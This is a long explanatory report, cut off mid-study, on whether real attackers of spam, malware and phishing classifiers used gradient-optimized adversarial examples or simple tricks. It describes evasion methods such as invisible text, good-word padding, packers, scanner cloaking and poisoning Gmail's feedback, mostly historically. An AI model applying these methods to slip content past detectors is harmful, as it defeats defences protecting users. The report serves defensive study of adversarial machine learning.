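# Did Real-World Attackers Use Optimized Adversarial Examples or Simple Evasion Tricks?

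## What separates an optimized adversarial example from a simple evasion trick?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a machine learning model get it wrong, without changing the correct answer. Researchers described such inputs for spam filters as early as 2004. Research grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently showed that an algorithm could find them for neural networks, the layered models used in modern image recognition. In the best-known demonstrations, the change to a picture is too small for a person to notice. By July 2024, the literature on attacks against machine learning had grown by more than 11,000 papers in under four years, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

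Most research on adversarial examples assumes an attacker who computes the best available change to an input. Spammers, phishers and malware authors also need to get past machine learning systems, but they have no particular reason to care whether their methods are elegant. The title of a 2022 position paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, gave a slogan to the suspicion that they mostly use simpler methods. Whether the slogan is true depends on the evidence, but also on what counts as computing a gradient and who counts as a real attacker.

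### Scores, thresholds and gradients

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. It converts each input into a list of numbers called features, computes a score from them, and compares the score with a threshold to make a decision. In a spam filter, the features are typically a 1 for each word that occurs in the message and a 0 for each word that does not. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) uses SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, as a case study. SpamBayes learns from old mail how strongly each word indicates spam. It combines the values for all the words in a new message and compares the result with two thresholds to label the message as spam, legitimate or "unsure". A spammer therefore only needs to get the score on the right side of a threshold, even if the message does not generally resemble legitimate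 mail.

The gradient is the list of numbers saying how much the model's output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. For a photograph, it holds one number per pixel value, and a positive number means that brightening the pixel raises the model's score. Someone who has the gradient knows which pixels to change, and in which direction, without trial and error. Developers compute gradients constantly because training a neural network uses the same calculus, applied to the model's internal settings instead of its input. Computing the gradient takes little compute for anyone with a copy of the model, but others have to get it from a substitute model or by watching how the detector responds.

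### What the definition requires

Apruzzese and colleagues define an adversarial example in terms of an original input x and a change ε that the attacker adds to it. Write y for the true label of x, and M(x) for the label that the model assigns. Three conditions must hold:

- x + ε still has the true label y;
- M(x) = y, so the model was right about the original;
- M(x + ε) ≠ y, so the model is wrong about the changed version.

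A spammer who deletes the sales pitch from a message will get it delivered, but the message fails the first condition because it is no longer spam. A phishing page that the detector would have missed anyway fails the second condition, however deceptive it is.

The definition doesn't restrict the size of ε or how the attacker finds it. A phisher who blurs a bank's logo by eye has made an adversarial example if the detector caught the sharp version but misses the blurred one. Some researchers reserve the term for examples produced by an algorithm, but NIST applies it to phishing pages with cropped and blurred images while reporting in the same passage that the phishers used no optimization. Because the term alone doesn't show whether an attacker used optimization, it is more useful to distinguish an optimized attack, in which an algorithm searches for the most effective change, from a simple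 evasion trick, which the attacker picks by guesswork or from knowledge of the trade.

Academic work usually adds a limit on size. In the standard formulation, which Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, set out before generalizing it, the attacker solves the following problem:

maximize L(x + ε, y) subject to ‖ε‖ₚ ≤ r

Here L is the loss, a number that is low when the model assigns the input to its true class y and rises as the prediction gets worse. The norm ‖ε‖ₚ measures the size of the change ε, and the limit r is fixed in advance. (Many papers write δ for the change and ε for the limit.) The ℓ₀ norm counts the entries that changed, the ℓ₂ norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the ℓ∞ limit is 0.03, every pixel can change by up to 3% of the range. Within limits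 like this, a model that labels a picture "school bus" with 94% confidence can label a nearly identical picture "ostrich" with 97%.

Gradients make this problem easy to solve. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss once and changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the result back within the limit.

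The limit stands in for the first condition of the definition, since a change too small to see can hardly have altered what the picture shows. This is reasonable for photographs, but critics of norm bounds object that it works poorly for much else. For spam, the ℓ₀ norm still makes some sense because it counts the words that the spammer inserted or misspelled. Programs are harder because one misplaced byte can stop the file from running. Demetrio and colleagues therefore replace the sum x + ε with a function that applies only edits known to leave the program working, such as filling unused space in the file. They measure the size of a change by counting the bytes that the attacker modified or injected. The algorithm then searches over those edits much as it would search over pixels. An optimized attack therefore need not be invisible or norm-bounded in the usual sense.

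### Five levels of effort

Attackers can put very different amounts of work into finding ε. We can usefully divide that range into five levels, though real attacks sometimes span two.

1. Blind manipulation: the attacker varies the input at random or in bulk, with no idea what the detector looks at, and lives off whatever gets through.
2. Expert guess: the attacker reasons from domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the trade. A phisher who knows that detectors read company names off the page blurs the logo. A spammer misspells the words that give spam away, or pads the message with words from ordinary letters.
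3. Probing by hand: the attacker submits variants to the detector, or to a stand-in such as a private mailbox behind the same filter, and keeps what gets through.
4. Automated search without gradients: a program generates variants, reads the detector's answers and uses them to choose the next variants.
5. Gradients computed on the target or a copy: the attacker differentiates the model itself, or a substitute for it, and follows the result.

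Only the last two levels are optimized attacks. The fourth still involves a good deal of sophisticated mathematics, even though the attacker has no access to gradients. NIST divides it by what the detector reveals. In score-based attacks, the attacker's program gets the model's confidence score, and a popular method changes the input slightly and estimates the gradient from the change in score. In decision-based attacks, it gets only the final label. The first of these, the Boundary Attack, took a random walk along the border between two classes. Recent methods of both kinds typically need fewer than a thousand queries. Against malware detectors, Demetrio and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which produces new variants from the more successful old ones, and gave it chunks of harmless software to insert. This reduced the number of queries because the algorithm no longer had to work out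 every byte of the padding.

An attacker can reach the fifth level without having the target model. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or borrows a substitute, uses its gradients to compute an adversarial example, and sends that example to the real system, hoping the two models make the same mistakes, which they often do. But the substitute has to approximate the target well and be smooth enough to differentiate, and Demetrio and colleagues caution that such a model is neither always available nor easy to build.

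The line between hand probing and automated search is the least sharp in the scheme. A person who tries forty variants and builds on the best one is also searching, only slowly. In automated search, a fixed rule rather than a person's judgment turns the last result into the next attempt. A script that sends ten thousand random variants and ignores the results doesn't qualify, because it only speeds up blind manipulation. A scheme that the programmer John Graham-Cumming presented at a spam conference in 2004 does count as optimization, though it needed only a second spam filter. As Huang and colleagues recount it, this statistical filter learned from the target filter's feedback which words would help a message through.

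### Knowing the model is a separate matter

The five levels describe how much an attack is optimized, not how much the attacker knows about the detector. A threat model, which describes the kind of attacker a defense has to withstand, conventionally covers the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. Knowledge includes things such as the target's training data, features and learning algorithm, while optimization is part of strategy. An attacker can have much of one and little of the other. A decision-based attack may start with no knowledge of the model and still be heavily optimized, while a former employee who knows a filter perfectly might just tell a friend to write longer messages.

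Attackers with the same knowledge of a detector can use very different strategies. In a 2021 contest, teams that started with no knowledge of seven phishing detectors had to alter ten phishing pages to get past all of them without changing how the pages looked. The winning team did this with 320 queries by making intricate changes to the pages' code. The fourth-placed team also got every page past every detector, but it used 9,982 queries, from which Apruzzese and colleagues infer that it had automated the work.

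The older terms "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" obscure this, partly because researchers use them inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper whose "gray-box" attacker knows nearly everything about the model except its training data, and another that calls an attacker with much the same knowledge "white-box". They propose the terms perfect, limited and zero knowledge instead, with a statement of which parts of the system the terms apply to. They exclude domain expertise from these categories because they think a threat model should state what the attacker knows about the target and assume the attacker is skilled.

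A "black-box" attack may combine very little knowledge of the target with a very elaborate strategy, so it isn't necessarily something an ordinary criminal would attempt. Apruzzese and colleagues warn that this combination may be unrealistic if a simpler strategy would have reached the same goal.

### A spam filter small enough to work by hand

An invented example shows what optimization buys. Suppose that a filter gives every word a weight, positive if the word suggests spam and negative if it suggests ordinary mail. The score of a message is the sum of the weights of the words in it:

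s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs and 0 if it does not. Because the score is a plain weighted sum, this is a linear model. Messages that score below 0 pass. A spammer's message scores 4.0.

One attacker knows the weights. The five most negative words that the message does not yet contain have weights of −1.2, −0.9, −0.8, −0.7 and −0.6. Adding them in order lowers the score from 4.0 to 2.8, 1.9, 1.1, 0.4 and finally −0.2, and the message passes. No set of four words would be enough, because the four most negative leave the score at 0.4. Words do not interact in a linear model, so the attacker can find the optimal attack by sorting the available words by weight and adding the most negative first until the message passes.

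Another attacker knows nothing about the weights and pastes in ordinary prose, whose new words average −0.1 each. Forty of them lower the score to exactly 0, which is not low enough to pass. The forty-first lowers it to −0.1, so this message passes too.

Both messages reach the inbox, and the optimized one is 36 words shorter. The value of that difference depends on how much each added word costs the spammer. If the spammer can hide the padding in white text at the foot of the message, where no reader sees it, extra words cost nothing and the first attacker's knowledge gives no advantage. Suppose instead that each added word costs c per message, perhaps because some recipients stop reading, and that finding out the weights costs K. Over N messages, the optimized attack is worthwhile only if 36cN is greater than K. A norm bound imposes an extreme version of such a cost. An ℓ₀ limit of ten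 words allows the first ten without penalty and forbids the eleventh, so only the optimized attack succeeds. With a limit of fifty, both succeed.

Huang and colleagues noted that real adversaries often do not need anything close to the best input for their purposes that gets through, although the theory of evasion had concentrated on finding it. They can stop looking once they find a message that passes and is good enough.

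The same filter shows why the line between probing and computing is thinner than the slogan suggests. The gradient of the score has one entry per word, and that entry is the rate at which s changes with xᵢ:

∂s/∂xᵢ = wᵢ

In a linear model, the weights are the gradient. If a spammer can see the filter's score, adding one word and seeing the score fall by 0.9 measures one entry of the gradient exactly, and repeating the test for every word would recover the whole gradient. If the spammer can see only whether a message passed, each test reveals less. For the version of the message that scores 0.4, another word that gets it into the inbox must have a weight below −0.4, and a word that doesn't must have a weight of −0.4 or higher. The spammer can't see those figures but does learn which words are strong. Collecting good words this way is a rough estimate of the gradient, one entry at a time, even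 if the spammer uses no calculus.

A spammer who patiently probes a filter by hand is not necessarily an optimizer. A filter may track hundreds of thousands of words, and Huang and colleagues doubt that a real attacker could send even one query for each. Most hand probing will therefore find a few useful words and leave the rest unknown. The shortcut also works only if the model is linear. In a neural network, the gradient changes from one input to the next, so a measurement made on one message is a reliable guide only to similar messages, and automated methods have to keep measuring as they go.

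### Who counts as a real attacker

In the slogan, a "real attacker" is someone who attacks a system in actual use and intends harm. Such an attack is an incident, while a demonstration by researchers or a hired test team is an exercise, even if the target is a commercial product with millions of users. The 2021 phishing contest was an exercise on both counts, since its contestants meant no harm and its detectors protected no one.

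Sources do not always distinguish between the two. In a passage on real-world evasion, NIST describes a New Jersey man who, according to federal prosecutors, wore wigs to get fake driver's licenses past a face recognition service as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. The same passage covers researchers who trained a copy of security company Proofpoint's email protection system and used what they learned to evade the original. NIST adds that the researchers' demonstrations led to no attacks in the wild. The fraud relied on a disguise, while the researchers used a more sophisticated method, a substitute model. Such research is good evidence that a method works, but only weak evidence that anyone with something to gain has found it worth using.

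MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, makes a similar distinction in ATLAS, its public catalog of attacks on AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a test team's exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if a hostile actor has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced a filter that lets users sort the catalog by these grades. Only the "realized" grade is direct evidence of what real attackers do, but it applies to a whole technique. If the technique is evasion in general, a phisher's use of a blurred logo is enough for it to count as "realized", even if no attacker has used an optimized example.

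## How did spammers, fraudsters and malware authors get past filters before 2022?

Most of what outsiders know about attacks on working filters comes from the companies that had to stop them, including spam-filter makers, antivirus firms, Google and Facebook. These companies saw far more real attacks than any university laboratory could, but they also had products to sell, and they usually saw only the finished message or file. A word that a spammer guessed looks the same as one that a program picked after ten thousand tests, so outsiders can often tell what attackers changed but not how they chose the change.

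### Misspellings and hidden text

Of the three groups, spammers left the longest record of evasion. The security company Sophos collected spam through "honeypots", decoys that exist only to attract it. In *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, Graham-Cumming (2004) examined 28 million of these messages from the ten months to April 2004. About 80% contained a trick to disguise the content. About 20% used simple spelling tricks, such as asterisks between letters or a stray accent, and 10% disguised web addresses.

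Other tricks exploited HTML, the code that formats web pages and many emails. A spammer could split the word "Viagra" with comment tags, which mail programs ignore, or with zero-width images, so that readers saw the whole word but a simple filter processed only fragments. Spammers also used "invisible ink", which is white text on a white background. One example had a friendly note from "Mom" about last night's dinner hidden below the advertisement. Both tricks lower the score in a filter that adds up word weights, because split words remove positive weights and invisible ink adds negative ones.

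These are expert guesses, level 2 on the scale of effort. The spammers knew that filters count words and needed to know little else about any particular filter. The tricks could also backfire, because honest senders almost never put a comment tag in the middle of a word, so a filter can treat one as evidence of spam. Over the ten months, the share of spam with HTML comments fell and the share with no tricks at all rose. Graham-Cumming concluded that some spammers had noticed the problem. Those who kept using tricks may have used more of them per message. Microsoft's Geoff Hulten reported a rise from 1.33 tricks per spam message in 2003 to 1.73 in 2004, according to notes on his talk on a wiki of Apache, the foundation behind the SpamAssassin filter. The honeypot figures, though, show only what spammers sent, not what reached inboxes.

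Phishers on Facebook went through a similar cycle, which Stein, Chen and Mangla described in *Facebook Immune System* (2011). The phishers first used stolen accounts to send messages with predictable subject lines to hundreds of the owners' friends. When Facebook filtered on the text, they inserted punctuation, HTML tags and images and varied the channels they used. Facebook then turned to users' spam reports, internet addresses and the odd formatting itself, which forced the phishers to route their traffic through networks of hijacked computers. The phishers evidently noticed when messages stopped arriving and changed them in response. That is at least a crude form of probing by hand (level 3), but Stein and colleagues don't report how many variants the phishers tried or how they picked them.

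### Which harmless words?

When spammers padded messages with harmless text, the way they chose the words made a measurable difference. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviewed the evidence on padding against "Bayesian" filters, a statistical type that includes SpamBayes. In Graham-Cumming's own test, random words got only 0.04% of the modified messages past the open-source filter POPFile. In a 2004 test by Greg Wittel and Felix Wu, adding 50 common English words beat SpamBayes but had no effect on another filter, CRM-114. Critics objected that the test messages lacked most of the header information that real filters rely on.

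Vendors' opinions on padding spam with innocent words matched what they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, claimed that padding worked against Bayesian filters. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, claimed that it had little effect. Paul Graham, the programmer who did most to popularize Bayesian filters, argued that spammers had no way of finding out the most innocent words in a person's mail, because these are the names of friends and the terms of their work, which differ for every recipient.

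Graham's argument is weaker for a large mail service that uses one filter for everybody. In 2005, Lowd and Meek tested that case in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, using 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled as spam or legitimate. They trained a naive Bayes filter, which weights each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and a maximum entropy filter, which fits all the weights together to separate the two classes as well as possible. Both score messages the same way as the small invented filter above.

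Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that adding words with a total weight of −1 would get half of the blocked spam through. An attacker whose words average −0.01 would therefore need 100 of them.

The researchers first tried word lists that an attacker could draw up without feedback from the filter. Random dictionary words had a positive average weight, so adding them tended to make a message look more like spam. Common English words helped, but the attacker needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. The best lists contained words that were frequent in news stories or online discussions but rare in spam, and the attacker needed fewer than 150 of these.

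Next, Lowd and Meek had a program send test messages to the filter. It started with one legitimate message and one spam message, and changed the legitimate one a word at a time until the filter classified it as spam. The changed message was then just over the spam threshold. The program added each dictionary word to it in turn and kept the words that made the filter classify it as legitimate again. A more thorough version also added spammy words to offset these good words and find out which of them were strongest.

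| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes: words needed (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words needed (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, no feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The frequency lists are expert guesses, and the test program is an automated search without gradients (level 4). Against the maximum entropy filter, the search cut the padding from 149 words to 9. Lowd and Meek considered it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million spams through, but thought that even 10,000 might be too many for a filter guarding 1,000 accounts. In a separate trial, the word lists found by testing cut the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and 99.9%. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on examples of the attack, both filters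 blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack.

The study used recorded mail and involved no spammers, but its failed dictionary attack is evidence of what real spammers were doing. Lowd and Meek attribute the positive weights of random words to the amount of real spam that already contained them. Spammers had therefore been padding blindly, at level 1, often enough for filters to learn the pattern. Individual users noticed it too, and Arndt (2006) complained in *Spam in Images*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, of a wave of messages whose only text was harmless gibberish.

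It is harder to say whether any spammer automated the search for good words. Graham-Cumming showed in 2004 that it could be done, using 10,000 messages to a single user. Two years later he was still urging researchers to find such attacks before spammers did, which suggests that he knew of no real case. Spammers did have the necessary feedback. Some of the Sophos messages contained "web bugs" (hidden images or silent sound files that alert the sender when someone opens the message). *The War Against Spam*, written around 2007 by Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, mentions spammers who regularly tested whether their mail was delivered. But web bugs also reveal which addresses are live, and the delivery tests may have been no more than a person checking an inbox. The evidence supports level 3 but is inconclusive about level 4.

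One spammer clearly knew that Gmail displayed only the last copy of a repeated attachment section. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account of attacks on Google's services, describes a message that contained the section several times. The spammer filled an earlier, invisible copy with the names of reputable websites. This is invisible ink again, adapted to Gmail. The spammer probably found the quirk by experimenting, although Bursztein doesn't describe how.

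### Text inside pictures

Spammers could also send their text as an image. Virus Bulletin's *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images* (2007) describes this as a way around the filter modules that analyze text. The advertisement looked much the same to a human reader, but the text classifier had no incriminating words to analyze.

Image spam had existed since at least 2003 and clearly spread in 2006, although its exact share of all spam is uncertain. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *The rise and rise of image-based spam*, cites figures from the security company IronPort that put it at 1% in June 2005 and 16% in June 2006. iTnews' *Spammers using images to evade detection* (2006) gives IronPort's June 2006 figure as 12%. By January 2007, IronPort's figure was 33%, according to iTnews' *No slowing growth of image spam in 2006* (2007).

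Filter makers responded with optical character recognition (OCR), which reads the text in a picture, and hashing, which computes a short fingerprint of each known spam image so that the filter can recognize further copies. Spammers found simple ways around both. Random dots changed the fingerprint of every copy, and random lines across the text disrupted the OCR software. Some spammers cut the picture into pieces that the mail program reassembled. Others sent animations in which frames of noise lasted a fraction of a second and the advertisement stayed up for many seconds or even minutes. In the most elaborate version, the spammer scattered the advertisement's pixels at random over two transparent frames. Neither frame was legible by itself, but the reader saw them merged.

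Some spammers used fonts so distorted that OCR could not read them, but people could hardly read them either, and the fonts soon disappeared. Graham-Cumming assumes that these messages did not sell anything. Spammers, like academic attackers, could change a message only so much, but their limit was how hard a customer would work to read it rather than the size of the change in pixels.

Accounts from the time differ on how well image spam worked. Graham-Cumming, by then an independent consultant, judged in November 2006 that current filters were coping. SpamAssassin's OCR plug-in merged the scattered frames before reading them, and other filters looked for signs such as an unusual palette or animation. About two months later, IronPort's product manager told a reporter that more image spam was getting past traditional filters, and that this was why spammers kept sending it. IronPort sold a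 rival to those filters, but the rapid growth of image spam somewhat supports its view.

Putting text in a picture was an expert guess, and so was blurring company logos, as phishers did in July 2022. Spammers added random dots to produce many variations of an image, without feedback on which ones worked. Each new trick answered a particular defense, so spammers were clearly following what filters did, but they could have learned that as easily from vendors' press releases as from tests. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they used a program to search for the most effective dots or lines.

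### Packed malware and borrowed news

Packing is a general-purpose way for malware authors to disguise their programs. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a small routine that restores the original in memory when the file is run, so the program still behaves the same way. A static classifier, which examines a file without running it, therefore examines the routine and a block of scrambled data instead of the malicious code.

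*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) argues that malware authors can evade all modern antivirus systems more easily with commodity packers than by using machine learning to craft undetectable malware. It cites in support a 2020 study by Hojjat Aghakhani and colleagues, whose title refers to the limits of classifiers that rely on static features. That is a narrower claim, since many antivirus products also watch what a program does once it runs. The existence of packers is therefore a strong reason to doubt that criminals needed gradients to defeat a static classifier, but weaker evidence that packing defeated every other defense.

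There is good evidence that criminals paid for this kind of help. Bursztein describes an "explosion" of underground services for making malicious files undetectable, including automated packers that came with a warranty and services that checked a file against many antivirus products. He concludes that attackers "actively optimize" against classifiers, but he uses the phrase for any effort to lower the detection rate, so it doesn't establish which level these services reached. He doesn't say whether any packer used the scan results to choose its next variant, which would put it at level 4. Buyers needed no skill whether or not the packer did this. These services are the most plausible place in the early record for optimized attacks to have gone unnoticed.

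In early 2020, TrickBot and Emotet, two of the best-known malware families of the time, carried text copied from news stories to evade detection. Emotet often installed TrickBot, which stole banking and personal data, on computers it had already infected. Trend Micro's *Trickbot, Emotet Use Text About Trump to Evade Detection* (2020) reports that Vitali Kremez of SentinelLab and the researcher known as MalwareHunterTeam found a TrickBot sample with sentences from an *Independent* story on President Trump's impeachment. The text was in fields that normally hold a program's name and description. Another sample carried text from a CNN article in added metadata tags, and Trend Micro found Emotet samples with the same technique. By 19 March, both families had switched to CNN's coverage of the coronavirus, according to WaterISAC's *When Technology Fails, It's Up to Users to Stop the Spread* (2020).

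The samples were real malware in circulation, so there is little doubt that criminals did this, but their reason for adding the text is open to interpretation. Kremez thought that it served as "goodware" strings to get past static machine learning, which would make it the malware equivalent of good words in spam. BleepingComputer, a security news site, described it as a common feature of crypters, tools that disguise malware by encrypting it. It said developers hoped that security software would have the harmless strings on a list of approved content. The target may therefore have been a learned model or a fixed list. Researchers had beaten Cylance's antivirus product with borrowed strings in 2019, so the idea was sound in principle, but SC Magazine's *Coronavirus news being used to sneak malware past AV programs* noted that nobody knew how well the tactic worked in practice.

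If a program had searched for the strings that most lowered a detector's score, there would be no reason for its search to favor the week's headlines, or to switch from impeachment to the pandemic when the news did. It looks more like the developers pasted in whatever respectable prose was at hand, which puts the technique at level 1 or 2, depending on whether they had a particular detector in mind.

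### Pages that scanners never saw

Phishers often hid the phishing page from the classifier, a practice known as cloaking. Many used phishing kits, which are ready-made code for setting up a fake site. When a browser requests a page, it reveals its internet address and sends a line of text, the User-Agent, that describes the software. A cloaking kit checks both against a list of known scanners and shows the fake login page only to visitors that don't match. If the User-Agent contains a word such as "bot" or the address belongs to a security company, the kit returns something harmless, such as a "page not found" error.

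Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, searched 2,933 real phishing kits for cloaking code and found it in 2,831, or 96.5%. (The abstract gives 2,933 as the number of kits with cloaking, but the breakdown in the paper adds up to 2,831.) All 2,421 kits from Cisco contained cloaking code, compared with 410 of the 512 (80%) from phishunt.io, a source of phishing data. The 80% rate may be the better guide to how common cloaking was, because the way Cisco collected its kits could explain why all of them had it.

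Zhang and colleagues then used cloaking to protect users, building a browser extension, Spartacus, that makes an ordinary user look like a scanner. Between November 2020 and July 2021, browsers with the extension visited 160,728 reported phishing addresses, and 82.3% of the sites did not show them the phishing content. Cloaking was therefore commonly used on live sites, not just included in the kits.

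Cloaking does not produce an adversarial example under the definition that Apruzzese and colleagues use. The scanner receives a page that really is harmless, so a classifier that labels it harmless has made no mistake. The failure occurs earlier, when the scanner collects the evidence. The kit's developer needs some domain expertise, which makes the method an expert guess, but the phisher who installs the kit needs none. The code does not show whether kit developers compiled their lists by watching which scanners visited or copied them from older kits.

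Later data suggest the method lasted. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that employees of five companies reported in 2024. Of 1,267 messages aimed at stealing passwords, 943 led to pages protected by Turnstile, a free Cloudflare service that legitimate sites use to keep out bots. At least 270 messages still carried long stretches of random text, much like the spam of twenty years before. All the messages had got past commercial filters, which is better evidence of success than a honeypot can provide. But a message typically combined several tricks, and the researchers could not determine which of them had beaten the filter.

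### Accounts, false reports and crowds

Filters also take the sender's reputation into account, so a spammer with a trusted account has less need to disguise the message. Taylor and colleagues describe spammers who used programs to create thousands of Gmail accounts and benefit from Google's good reputation. They got past the CAPTCHA, the puzzle meant to keep programs out, by forwarding the images to people who were either paid to solve them or thought they were unlocking a different website. The Koobface malware on Facebook showed the puzzle to the owner of the infected computer and warned that the system would shut down unless they solved it. Stein and colleagues report that Koobface passed the CAPTCHA about as often as a human would.

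Stolen accounts were more useful than fake ones because their owners' friends already trusted them, and attackers on Facebook used them more carefully. Bursztein adds that limits on activity per account or internet address had created a busy black market in both. These methods defeat reputation scores and rate limits, and they don't fit neatly into the five levels. The attackers used a lot of automation to produce identities, not to find better changes to the message.

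Gmail's filter learns partly from people who click "Not spam" on messages in their spam folders. Some of the most advanced spam groups exploited this by reporting huge amounts of their own spam as legitimate. Bursztein counts at least four large campaigns of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This was data poisoning, an attack on a model's training, because the spammers changed the labels the filter learned from rather than the messages. If it worked, the filter would shift its boundary between spam and legitimate mail and let later spam through unaltered.

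Such a campaign requires many accounts but very little knowledge of the model. A paper by Google's engineers had explained a decade earlier that clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" fed into each sender's reputation. The campaigns look like an expert guess carried out in bulk. Google could presumably see the coordinated clicks, which are stronger evidence of intent than a strange word in a message. But Bursztein calls the campaigns attempts and doesn't say how much spam they got through. He also doesn't say whether the groups adjusted each campaign to the results of the last, which would move them up to level 3.

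The best-known case of a crowd corrupting a model is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users, who had no filter to evade and no money to gain, taught it to post racist messages. Raff and colleagues blame a design that let Tay update itself from live Twitter data without human approval. Users could have probed Tay by hand, reading its replies and repeating whatever got a reaction, but many may just have joined in. Raff and colleagues left Tay out of their review of MITRE's case studies because people had done all the work by hand. Excluding manual attacks will make real attacks look more technical than they are, because it removes the simplest ones before counting.

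Raff and colleagues report that fraudsters in China animated stolen photographs with deepfakes to pass a government tax office's face recognition check and obtain $77 million through false invoices. The fraudsters made an expert guess that a convincing copy of a real person's face would fool the system. They needed modern software to make the copy but, as far as the account shows, did not search for an error in the recognition model.

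## What did researchers find when they looked for optimized attacks in real traffic?

Vendors' accounts of spam and malware usually describe the altered message but not how the attacker arrived at it. But two teams searched large collections of real attacks for signs that an algorithm had designed the changes. One examined phishing pages from July 2022, and the other examined pornographic advertisements posted on Chinese websites in 2018. Neither found an optimized attack. The strength of this evidence depends on which attacks could have entered the samples and whether the researchers would have recognized an optimized one.

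### A hundred suspicious phishing pages

The phishing study is the main evidence for the slogan that real attackers don't compute gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues asked a leading security company, which they do not name, whether it encountered adversarial examples in its daily work. The company ran a commercial detector that judged web pages by their appearance. Several image classifiers each did one job, such as identifying the logo, comparing the page with the real site or finding the login form, and together they scored how likely the page was to be phishing. The detector blocked or allowed most pages automatically and sent those with middling scores to human analysts.

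The researchers restricted their search to the 40 sites that phishers imitated most often in July 2022. The detector analyzed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and was uncertain about 9,174. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of these for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100, after about 4,600 pages. The detector had been uncertain about the pages they discarded because those pages looked unlike anything in its training data. A brand might have introduced a new logo, for example, or keep changing its background, as Netflix does. The two researchers then analyzed the 100 pages independently and met regularly to resolve disagreements.

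| What the phisher had done | Pages (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Overlaid or repeated forms and images | 10 |
| Added a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised the "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

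The counts add up to 147 because many pages combined several tricks. Most made it harder for software to read the company's name, and six pages had neither a name nor a logo. One page asked for a "Passwrd". A phisher who knew that detectors read text off the page could have thought of any of these tricks, much as image spammers had 16 years earlier. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the methods required few resources, worked to some degree and were unlikely to have been computed using gradients.

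Some of the 100 pages may not have been attacks on the detector at all. A stretched logo or an odd font may be the result of careless copying rather than an attempt to fool a machine. The researchers had no clean versions of the pages to run through the detector, so they could not check that the alterations had caused the uncertain scores. Nor could they check that the detector would classify the original correctly, which the strict definition of an adversarial example requires.

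A larger study found similar alterations on pages whose makers probably had no chance to test the detectors. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, collected 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023 and ran them through detectors from the research literature. Even after retraining on a shared list of brands, six of these detectors missed an average of 38.6% of the pages that imitated brands on the list. The researchers reviewed 6,000 failures by hand and identified 13 kinds of visible manipulation. Some pages had no logo or no login form, and one showed Facebook's lower-case name in capitals. The researchers also tested nearly invisible changes to logos, but they generated those themselves with published algorithms.

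Phishers had little reason to optimize against academic prototypes, so the misses mostly show how easily such detectors fail on pages that weren't designed to evade them. The collection does have an advantage over the July 2022 sample, because it came from addresses reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. A page could therefore be included even if every automatic detector had confidently classified it as harmless.

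### Did the pages fool people?

A phishing page that gets past a detector still has to convince a person to type in a password. If simple tricks made pages look obviously fake, phishers would have a reason to try subtler ones.

Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 20 screenshots to 126 people recruited through social media. Two showed genuine pages, and the other 18 showed phishing pages from late 2022 that a commercial detector had failed to catch with confidence. Without mentioning phishing, the researchers asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that each screenshot showed a web page of a popular brand. The average for the phishing pages was about 4. A fake Instagram login page, which everyone saw first, scored about 4.8, while a crude imitation of Netflix scored about 3. People interested in computing were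 only slightly more skeptical, with an average of 3.98 against 4.27 for the rest.

The question was deliberately neutral, which also made it ambiguous. Someone could agree that a clumsy copy showed a Netflix page without being willing to enter a password there. The study also had no ordinary phishing pages for comparison. Another team pointed this out and then ran a study that included them.

That team, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, recruited 470 people in the United States and told them that the task was to spot phishing. Everyone judged 15 screenshots, seven of them genuine. For half of the participants, the other eight were ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw four pages that the researchers had altered to beat a detector of their own, and four drawn from the 100 pages that Apruzzese and colleagues had collected. (Only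 28 of those pages imitated brands in the study.)

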